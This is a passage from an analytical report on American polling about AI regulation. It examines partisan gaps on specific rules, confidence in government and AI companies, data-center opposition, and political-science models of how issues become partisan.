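| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |

Some of the organizations behind these polls have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute released polling from competitive House districts and Senate races together with a call for AI legislation from an official of the AI Policy Network (*New Polling*, 2026). Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Such sponsors can influence which questions are asked and which results are stressed, though their polls can still be accurate. The AI Policy Institute headed one chapter of its report "Partisan differences are negligible" and called the 11-point difference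 on export controls the widest in its study. But in the same report, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would bar a local data center that had no AI-specific rules, a gap of 14 points.

Age can divide voters more than party does. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation. This 22-point gap is almost four times the gap between the parties.

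### Why the gap depends on the question

The largest gaps in the table come from questions about whether government should do more than it does now. Even within one question, the gap can depend on the amount of regulation, as in a 2023 Ipsos poll listed in Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government’s Role in Regulating AI*. In that poll, 45% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI, a gap of 14 points. Including those who wanted a minor role, the totals were 93% and 84%, a gap of 9 points. Republicans mostly accept that government should oversee AI, but they want less oversight than Democrats do.

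Answers to these questions also reflect opinions of the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a far larger gap when it named politicians, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the issues Annenberg tested, which included immigration, inflation and the economy.

Answers to the Georgia poll may partly reflect the same loyalty. Interviewing began eight days after Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, and the question's alternative to government action was for companies to regulate themselves. Republicans who had followed the news could have recognized self-regulation as the president's policy. But the accord can't be the main reason for such large gaps, since Annenberg had found a 24-point gap more than six months earlier.

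General questions do not always produce a large gap between the parties. Vanderbilt asked a general question, and Republicans were slightly more in favor than Democrats. Axios described the question as being about regulating technology companies, which some Republicans may find more appealing than regulation in general. In Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans*, 57% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans supported heavy regulation of AI development, a gap of 7 points even with the word "heavily" in the question.

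Specific rules usually have small gaps because they give people something to judge besides the size of government. An off switch or a label on a deepfake has an obvious purpose, and neither party's leaders have spent years campaigning against it. The purpose that a pollster gives for a rule can still move the parties in opposite directions, and the AI Policy Institute's survey is a good place to see this because the same people answered several questions about checking AI models before release:

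- On national-security testing of the most capable models, Republicans were 9 points more favorable than Democrats.
- On a formal safety review process, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were in favor.
- On mandatory safety testing before release, support was 72% in both parties.
- On another formal-review question from the survey, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favor, as Cervantes (2026) reported in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

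The gap therefore ranged from −9 to 12 points on broadly the same policy. The institute had also asked voters to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach. The comparison with drug approval may remind people of a large federal agency, whereas national security is a traditional Republican concern. A law's supporters could present government testing in terms that both parties like, though opponents could just as easily describe the same law as bureaucracy.

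A poll question that mentions competition with China as a drawback of AI rules can open a partisan gap that a milder drawback would not, because the parties disagree about how much the race matters. In March 2025, 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought protecting the US lead over China in AI was a worthwhile goal, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. In September 2026, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important, while most people in both parties agreed on keeping AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported.

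The choice between safety and beating China also divides Trump's voters. *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 54% of Trump voters who do not identify with his MAGA movement preferred safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split 42% to 42% between that option and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer safeguards. A later Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet they were divided on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

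Voters as a whole are divided too. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. 43% chose limited regulation and 33% chose strict rules.

**International coordination.** In a Gallup poll reported by Vigers and Lall, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies. This 28-point gap exaggerates the disagreement, since only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone and others preferred a small group of close allies. A Fox News poll offered only two options, coordinating with other countries or acting independently, and the parties were about 20 points apart. The gap nearly disappears when pollsters describe what the countries would do together. In February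 2026, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told the Program for Public Consultation that they favored a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the parties were 6 points apart on coordinating with allies on standards.

**Preemption.** Few voters in either party want to stop states from regulating AI. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans supported doing so. The most popular option in both parties, chosen by 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, was to let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws six months earlier, but most Republican voters had evidently not adopted his position.

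Polls from campaigners and industry are harder to use. Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that the bill to block state laws came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and 71% then wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The wording contains a party cue. Demand Progress also asked only Democrats this question, so the result can't be compared across parties. RCR Wireless reported that voters preferred a national framework to state-led regulation in a June 2025 Morning Consult poll commissioned by TechNet, a technology industry group. But a voter can want national rules eventually and state rules in the meantime. Neither poll shows that people want states to lose their powers before Congress passes national rules.

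The widest partisan gap on any AI policy is over where to build data centers. In Georgia, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed more data centers, a gap of 32 points. Opponents named the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use as their main concerns. The parties already disagree about environmental protection, so this gap may reflect that older dispute more than views on AI safety laws.

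### Has the gap widened?

The answer differs by type of question, and for several types nobody has established a valid trend.

| Type of question | Recent gaps | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | −5 to 12 | Narrowed from 2023 to August 2025; no valid trend by party since then |
| Government should do more, or has done too little | 19 to 24 | No clear change during 2026; no valid trend from 2023 |
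| Specific rules | −11 to 12 | No clear widening from 2025 to 2026; possible Republican decline on tests and audits |
| Regulation with a stated cost | 6 to 9 | No valid trend, because the stated cost differs between polls |
| International coordination | 1 to 28 | Flat on an autonomous weapons treaty from 2025 to 2026; otherwise no valid trend |
| Preemption of state laws | −4 | No valid trend |

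Comparing different pollsters' questions is an unreliable way to measure change in the partisan gap. Annenberg and Vanderbilt interviewed people during the same weeks in early 2026, but Annenberg found a gap of 24 points and Vanderbilt found one of −5. That 29-point difference is about twice the 15-point increase between Pew's 2024 poll, which found a gap of 9 points, and Annenberg's, which would suggest a more alarming trend.

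The partisan gap may still have really widened since August 2025, but the change of president makes this hard to detect with questions about the government's record. The Program for Public Consultation mostly avoids this problem by asking people to judge a rule it describes. If its next survey finds that Republican support for audits has fallen again, from 73%, that would be the first solid sign of a party turning against a specific AI safety rule.

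## Concern, trust and views of AI companies by party

Since 2023, Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI and less confident in the government's ability to regulate it. These attitudes have shifted much more than support for AI rules, on which the partisan gap has not clearly widened. The table shows five questions that Pew Research Center has asked more than once, with figures from its reports *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), and from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues.

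| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 → 2026 | 46% → 56% | 59% → 49% | −13 → 7 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | 58% → 75% | 70% → 68% | −12 → 7 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 → 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | −16 → 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 → 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | −1 → 12 |
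| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment, January → August 2026 | 50% → 62% | 31% → 47% | 19 → 15 |

On every question except the one about data centers, the gap moved by 13 to 29 points and Democrats became the more negative party. In surveys as large as Pew's, the margin of error on such a change is only about ±5 points.

### Concern about AI

Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties hardly changed.

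Between 2023 and 2025, Republican concern fell from 59% to 50% while Democratic concern rose from 46% to 51%, which closed the gap. By June 2026 Democrats were the more concerned party, by 56% to 49%. Concern among all adults was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so the national figure does not show these shifts. Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults in June 2026 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), and the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about ±4 points.

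Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI rose only from 9% to 10%, while the share who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%.

Concern about AI changed mostly at the ideological ends of the parties. It rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party. Strong partisans usually know best where their leaders stand, so this pattern is consistent with people taking their views of AI from their party. Party switching can't explain much of the change, because party support has recently shifted by only a few points.

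A Fox News poll supports Pew's finding that concern rose among Democrats better than its finding that concern fell among Republicans. In December 2025, 63% of voters in the Fox poll were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Worry had risen by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. If each party made up about 40% of the sample, worry among Republicans would have risen by about 2 points, whereas Pew found a clear fall in their concern. The difference may come from the questions, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. A Republican who grew more excited without growing less worried would leave Pew's "more concerned" group but give Fox the same answer as before.

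The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose by 17 points in two years, while the Republican share stayed about the same. In early 2026, 35% of Democrats feared losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 21% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026).

Axios (2026) suggested that part of the shift reflects young people's fears about entry-level jobs, since younger voters lean Democratic. Age can explain only a little of the shift. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points. If young adults made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, a 12-point rise among them alone would move the partisan gap on jobs by about 1 point, while the actual gap moved by 19 points.

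### Speed and extinction

Both parties think AI is moving too fast, but Democrats are more likely to think so. In AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. YouGov's polls from earlier in the year show smaller gaps:

- In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points (YouGov (2026)).
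- At the end of May, in response to a slightly different question, the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points (YouGov (2026)).
- In July they were 68% and 56%, a gap of 12 points (YouGov).

The partisan gap may have grown over the summer, since Republicans had a clear signal from their president by September. The Los Angeles Times reported that leaders of the top AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one because of China. But YouGov's changes are small enough to be sampling error, and AP-NORC's figure isn't comparable with YouGov's.

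In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to be sampling error. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax before the poll, which may have influenced some Republicans.

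This result is not directly comparable with a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, because the questions differed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans then believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably agree with that and still deny that the risk is high. The gap on a "high risk" question might therefore already have been 16 points in 2023.

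The partisan gap in the ABC poll was even wider on economic inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it. Fox News had found no such divide ten months earlier, when more than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Fox asked what would happen, whereas ABC asked about a risk, which implies harm. Republicans may expect inequality to grow without considering it a danger. If so, the ABC gap reflects an old disagreement about inequality more than different expectations of AI.

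### Confidence in the government

The reversal on whether the government can regulate AI, a movement of 29 points, is the largest change in the table. The change of president is the obvious explanation, and it becomes clearer if the parties are labeled by who held the White House:

| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Party out of the White House | President's party | Difference |
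|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Biden) | 70% (Republicans) | 54% (Democrats) | 16 |
| 2026 (Trump) | 74% (Democrats) | 61% (Republicans) | 13 |

The party out of power was less confident by a similar amount both times. Democrats and Republicans simply exchanged roles.

Fox News polls show the same reversal. In 2023, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans were confident that the government could properly regulate AI. In June 2025, within five months of Trump's return to office, the figures were 30% and 52%. The signed gap (Democrats minus Republicans) had gone from 19 to −22 points. Confidence among all voters hardly changed. It was 36% in January 2026, and Fox News described the lack of faith in government as largely consistent since 2023.

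The reversal had begun earlier. Anderson and Bishop reported that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Few people could have seen any results of his AI policy by then. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Democrats evidently still had faith in AI regulation itself, though the parties may also differ on the European Union for reasons unrelated to AI.

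Among Republicans, approval of the government's AI policy depends on attachment to Trump. In October 2026, 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans, according to ABC's story on the poll, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved. Republicans are less united when a question doesn't name Trump. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that in May they were divided on whether government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI.

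A change of president can have this effect through policy as well as party loyalty. Trump canceled Biden's AI order and has tried to stop states from writing their own rules, so a Democrat who wants binding rules has good reason to lose confidence in the government, whatever they think of Trump. The polls can't separate the effects of loyalty and policy, because the president's party and AI policy changed on the same day in January 2025.

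Confidence in the government is a poor predictor of support for AI regulation. Democrats have lost confidence in the government as a regulator, yet 80% of them said in an ABC poll that it wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. A Republican who says the government can handle AI may mean that it is right to leave the companies alone.

### Confidence in AI companies

Pew's question about companies is a useful comparison because elections don't change who runs them. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful and Republicans less so, leaving a 12-point gap.

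The gap on companies moved by 13 points and the gap on government by 29. If the shift on companies reflects a general change in how each party feels about AI, the other 16 points of the shift on government are specific to the government and probably come from the change of president. This division is rough, since the heads of the largest AI companies have appeared with Trump at the White House and some Democrats may distrust the companies for that reason.

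Ratings of individual companies also point to a political shift. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of the most visible US companies, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points, Axios reported. These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with the percentage-point gaps in other polls. But 12 points is large for this survey, since the average party difference among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). Party differences also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

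The trend for OpenAI has two technical weaknesses, both of which appear in the method note published by Axios (2026):

- About 325 people rate each company, perhaps 130 from each party. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about ±5 points on the party difference and ±7 on a change in it. The 11-point rise would still be significant, but its true size could be anywhere from 4 to 18 points.
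- Harris changed its scoring in 2026, adding a measure of relevance and dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes. It found that company scores differed from the old model by only 0.1 points on average. An average across companies and parties doesn't rule out a larger effect on the party difference for one company.

Anthropic is the exception among AI companies, with a party difference of only 1 point. It ranks 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Early in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The ratings date from February 13 to March 3, so many respondents may not have heard of the dispute. The 2027 ratings will better show whether the dispute changed how the parties see the company.

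The carmaker Tesla shows how much politics can affect a company's reputation. Its ranking fell from 8th in 2021 to 95th in 2025, which Axios (2025) attributed to the political activism of its chief executive, Elon Musk. By then, Republicans rated Musk's companies more favorably than Democrats did. In 2026, however, Tesla had one of the most improved reputations, according to The Harris Poll, so such shifts need not be permanent.

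### Data centers and the environment

Concern about the environment may bring an older party divide into the politics of AI. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what effect AI would have in 13 areas, and the partisan gap in expecting harm was widest on the environment. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a 21-point gap. The gap was 16 points on jobs, 9 on privacy and, in the spring survey, 4 on medical research.

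The partisan gap in concern about AI's environmental impact used to be fairly small. In a 2025 poll by EPIC, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, it was 13 points, smaller than for any other industry in the poll (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). By September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned, up from about half the year before, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Democrats accounted for much of the national increase, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

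Data centers have become unpopular in both parties. Between January and August 2026, the share of people who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 points among Democrats, so the gap narrowed. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24% to 42%. In an October ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said they opposed a new data center in their community.

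Polls differ on whether the partisan gap on data centers is growing. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports a July poll in which attitudes had become more negative and more polarized in six months. Annenberg's surveys, like Pew's, showed a slightly smaller gap over a similar period. But Republicans are clearly opposed on balance. In August, opponents of a nearby data center outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

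Republican voters turned against data centers while Trump was promoting them, so a president's support doesn't always persuade his party's voters. Local effects may matter more to people than his opinion. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that half of the opponents in a Gallup poll mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Republican leaders are also divided. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, announced a statewide moratorium on new data centers in August.

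The danger for AI safety laws is that voters come to see any restriction on AI as an environmental measure, which would attract Democrats and put off some Republicans. But rural Republicans fighting a data center could instead ally with people who want AI rules for other reasons.

### Which party voters trust, and how much they care

About half of Americans trust neither party on AI. In ABC's October poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more, 19% the Republicans, and 49% neither, according to The Pulse of NH. In April, about half had also chosen neither, but the two parties were roughly even. In AP-NORC's September poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was.

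Party loyalty appears much stronger when a pollster reports only the two parties as choices. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. A two-party question probably measures which party people like in general, while a "neither" option shows how many have no view of the parties on AI in particular.

The polls are less clear about how much AI matters to voters. In May 2026, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, neither question made respondents choose between AI and other concerns such as the cost of living.

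How much attention people pay to AI is a rough substitute for how they rank it among other issues. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The gap was 5 points in the spring, but a change from 5 to 9 is well within sampling error. If anything, Democrats may be following AI more closely, which would make it a more rewarding issue for Democratic politicians than for Republican ones.

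### Early signals and records of who is in office

Party trust, especially the share of voters who trust neither party, is the most promising early signal, because voters have to connect an issue with a party before they can reject a law for being the other party's. If that share fell from about half to, say, 30%, and most of those who made up their minds chose their own party, AI would be turning into a partisan issue even if support for specific rules had not yet changed. There was little sign of this between April and October 2026.

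Views of AI companies could also change before support for rules does. Republicans who come to see OpenAI or Nvidia as on their side have a new reason to oppose rules that burden those companies. Company ratings have already shifted, while the partisan gap in support for most specific rules remains small.

Concern about AI is a weaker candidate for an early warning sign. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, but Republican support for regulation rose over the same period in Echelon Insights' polling. If falling concern eventually reduces support for regulation, the delay is long. Republican support for government tests and audits was lower in 2026, which would fit such a delay, but that decline may be partly due to chance.

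Republicans were more concerned under Biden and Democrats are more concerned under Trump, so concern might depend on who is president. The timing suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. Pew found the parties almost equally concerned in mid-June 2025, even though Fox found that same month that their confidence in the government had already reversed completely.

The partisan gaps in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and in approval of Trump's handling of it depend mainly on who is in office. Both gaps will probably reverse when a Democrat next becomes president, even if nobody's views on AI rules change. An analyst who uses questions about the government's record as a warning of polarization should compare only polls taken under the same president.

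## How an issue becomes partisan

A change of president can quickly reverse the parties' confidence in government, but it takes more to turn one party's voters against a particular AI law. Voters may follow their party's leaders once they learn that those leaders oppose the law. A gap can also open without leaders' involvement if the law is stricter than one party's voters wanted. The law's supporters may be able to keep leaders from turning their voters against it by recruiting sponsors from both parties, but if Republican voters simply think the law goes too far, the remedy is to change it.

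### How a leader's position reaches voters

The best-known account of how leaders shape opinion is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), in which the political scientist John Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed views on specific issues. They put an answer together when asked, mostly from the ideas that come to mind first. Many of those ideas reach them through the news, from politicians and other prominent people.

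Zaller called this the receive-accept-sample model. People must first receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics, and then they accept or resist it. They tend to resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict, according to the summary in *John Zaller's RAS Model*. When a pollster calls, people sample from the messages they have accepted, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

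Suppose Republican leaders attack an AI law, and 60% of the Republicans who hear the attack accept it. If 90% of attentive Republicans but only 20% of inattentive ones hear it, it persuades 54% of the first group (0.9 × 0.6) and 12% of the second. Inattentive Republicans catch up only if the attack becomes so common that people who avoid political news hear it too. Attentive Democrats also hear the attack, but they recognize it as Republican and reject it. Some less attentive Democrats accept it because they don't know where it came from.

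The model therefore predicts that the parties will differ most among people who know the most about politics. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, showed this pattern in a 2008 survey on eight issues as different as taxes, abortion, handguns and the Iraq war. Opinion about the federal budget deficit is an even clearer case. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important in 2007, under a Republican president, but less likely in 2011, under a Democratic one. The difference was largest among the best informed in both years.

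The Vietnam War provides Zaller's best evidence that well-informed people don't reach opposite conclusions by reasoning independently. Between 1964 and 1966, pro-war messages grew louder, and moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war. Highly informed liberals turned against it, because they were hearing an antiwar message that had not yet reached the others. Independent reasoning would not easily explain why liberals moved in opposite directions depending on how closely they followed the news.

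Zaller originally gave experts a large role in shaping leaders' positions, but by 2012 he thought interest groups and activists mattered more. On abortion, feminists won influence over Democratic nominations and religious conservatives over Republican ones, and the parties' candidates then gave voters a clear choice. Politicians also guess how voters will react before they take a position, so a party cue is partly a response to public opinion. A Republican senator who sees that most Republican voters want AI rules may not attack such rules.

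### Tests of whether voters follow

If a poll shows that a politician's supporters share the politician's view of AI rules, they may have adopted it from the politician or chosen the politician because of it. Panel surveys can show whether the view or the support came first. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) used them to reanalyze four cases in which a campaign had supposedly made voters judge politicians by an issue. Lenz's later book, *Follow the Leader?*, concluded that people mostly adopt the positions of politicians they already prefer.

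Zaller called this perhaps the strongest evidence yet that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters. But Lenz also found that voters who had adopted a party's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they voted in that election. If this applies to AI, a gap from party cues could grow large in polls without losing the law's sponsors many votes. Lenz's evidence covers only a few cases and short periods, so voters may come to care more about an adopted position over time.

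The most direct test in real politics comes from Denmark. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard interviewed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011. The researchers had guessed which welfare programs the parties might cut after the financial crisis, and asked about them in advance. Two parties on the right then suddenly backed cutting the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two. Later the prime minister, who led one of these parties, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement program.

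After the two parties changed their position on the benefit cut, their voters' average support for it rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Support for ending early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among voters of the prime minister's party. Other parties' voters did not change their views. In one of the two cases, the interviews before and after the change in party position were less than two months apart, which left little time for other events to cause the shift in opinion.

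These are changes in an average score, so they don't mean that 15% of voters switched sides. Still, a shift of this size in only one party would stand out even in a US poll of 1,000 people. But the Danish leaders acted suddenly and clearly, and American politicians have not acted suddenly or clearly on AI.

Similarly, Nemčok et al. (2025) found that supporters of Finland's governing parties adopted their parties' positions even when these did not fit their ideology. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* describes a study in which politicians sent letters to constituents. A letter that only stated the politician's position made people more likely to support something they had opposed, and a long justification had no clear additional effect.

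Voters can also react to the opposing party's position. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans about a hypothetical trade agreement and randomly varied which parties backed it. Support fell when a person's own party opposed the deal or when the opposing party supported it. An AI law could therefore lose Republican voters because Democrats champion it, even if no Republican leader attacks it.

Voters do not always follow their party's leaders. Slothuus and Bisgaard, in *Party over Pocketbook*, found that party cues strongly influenced people's opinions even on policies in which they had a financial stake, but did not make them go against their own interests. In a Danish referendum on joining a European institution, people adopted their party's position if it matched their existing view of Europe or if they had mixed feelings, and resisted it if it conflicted with their view (Leeper and Slothuus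 2016). Many voters have mixed feelings about AI, which makes them persuadable. Voters are less persuadable about a data center next door. Republican opposition to data centers grew while Trump was promoting them.

People who care a lot about an issue may change party instead. Zaller describes a study by Achen and Bartels that followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997, while the parties were dividing over abortion. The correlation between party and abortion views rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change party rather than their opinion. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 18* that this sorting was central to how the modern parties formed, as leaders made their positions clear enough for voters to choose between them. Few people have probably changed party over AI so far,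 since about half of Americans trust neither party on it.

### The thermostat

A gap can also grow when nobody follows a leader or changes their mind about what the law should be. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat only while the room is colder than its setting. His model is:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy a person wants, P is the amount they think exists, and R is how much more they want. If R is positive, they want government to do more, and if it is negative, they want it to do less. If regulation increases and people notice, R falls even though P* is unchanged.

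The model can produce a partisan gap if the parties prefer different amounts of policy. For example, on a scale of AI regulation from 0 to 10, Democrats might want a level of 7 on average and Republicans 5, with preferences in each party normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how many people in each party would then want more regulation at different levels of existing policy.

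| Existing level of regulation | Democrats who want more | Republicans who want more | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 6 |
| 4 | 93% | 69% | 24 |
| 6 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| 9 | 16% | 2% | 14 |

When there is little regulation, nearly everyone wants more and the parties look united. As regulation increases, it satisfies most Republicans before most Democrats, so the partisan gap in support for more regulation grows and then shrinks, even though the parties' preferred levels stay 2 points apart. A successful AI law could thus widen the gap simply by giving many Republicans as much regulation as they wanted.

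A gap can also open if the parties want the same amount of regulation but disagree about how much exists. If everyone wants a level of 6, a Democrat who puts the current level at 2 will want much more, while a Republican who puts it at 5 will want only slightly more. Trump's accord with the AI companies could have this effect. A Republican may think it brought the companies under control, while a Democrat may point out that it created no new legal requirements. The reversal in the parties' confidence in government after Trump took office may partly reflect such differences in perception.

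Wlezien's model applies best to questions about whether government should do more. A question about whether companies should have to pass a government test before using AI for hiring comes closer to measuring P*, the amount of policy people want, so new regulation should affect the answers less. A growing partisan gap on a question that describes a specific rule is therefore a better sign that a party's voters have turned against that rule.

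The model also depends on people noticing policy. Few Americans could say what Biden's AI order required, and probably not many more noticed when Trump revoked it. Republican support for regulation rose between 2023 and August 2025, which fits a thermostatic reaction to Trump's deregulation, but it could also have risen because more people were using AI and hearing about its risks.

### What each process predicts

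The timing of a change, and which voters change, can help to show what caused it.

| Process | Who moves | When | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party cue | Supporters of the party whose leaders take a new position, or of the party opposing them | Soon after voters hear the position | Attentive supporters move first |
| Thermostatic reaction | Both parties, in the same direction but by different amounts | After people notice a policy change | "Do more" questions move, while support for a described rule changes little |
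| Different perceptions of policy | Often both parties, in opposite directions | When the presidency changes hands | The parties disagree about what current policy does |
| Sorting | People who change party | Usually over years | The gap does not grow if people stay in the party they first named |

A daily survey by the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones offers unusually good evidence on timing. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI, and he had 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026 (Jones, 2024, *Support for AI Development*). Average Republican support rose above Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed there. The change came just after Trump's election victory but before he took office and canceled Biden's order, so a thermostatic reaction to new policy cannot explain it. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support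 a powerful technology when their own party holds power.

About 330 people answer each month, so the exact month of the crossover is uncertain. Jones also recruits from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country. His question is about developing AI rather than regulating it, and a Republican could become more enthusiastic about the technology while still wanting the government to test it.

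Republican support for government tests and audits may have fallen between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, a change closer to what an AI law would face. Federal policy became less strict in those months, so a thermostatic reaction, if there was one, should have raised Republican support. A cue from Trump, who signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, would explain a fall better. If the fall was real and his cue caused it, it should have been largest among Republicans who follow the news closely. The pollster could check this.

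### Four triggers in state legislatures

Few voters can follow a party's position on AI until its politicians have settled on one. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies state legislators before the parties had settled on positions. It reports a survey of legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and examines AI bills that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

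Legislators in the survey agreed on general aims. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about how strictly to regulate it. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building up the government's expertise in AI.

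Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators who received the survey took part, a response rate of about 2%. They came from 44 states, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a partisan gap is roughly ±17 points, and the survey could easily miss a real difference. Those who replied may also have been unusually interested in AI. The fieldwork ended months before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are a baseline and only weak evidence of where legislators stand now.

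The bills show how lawmakers behaved when they had to vote on something specific.

| Bill | Main concern | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
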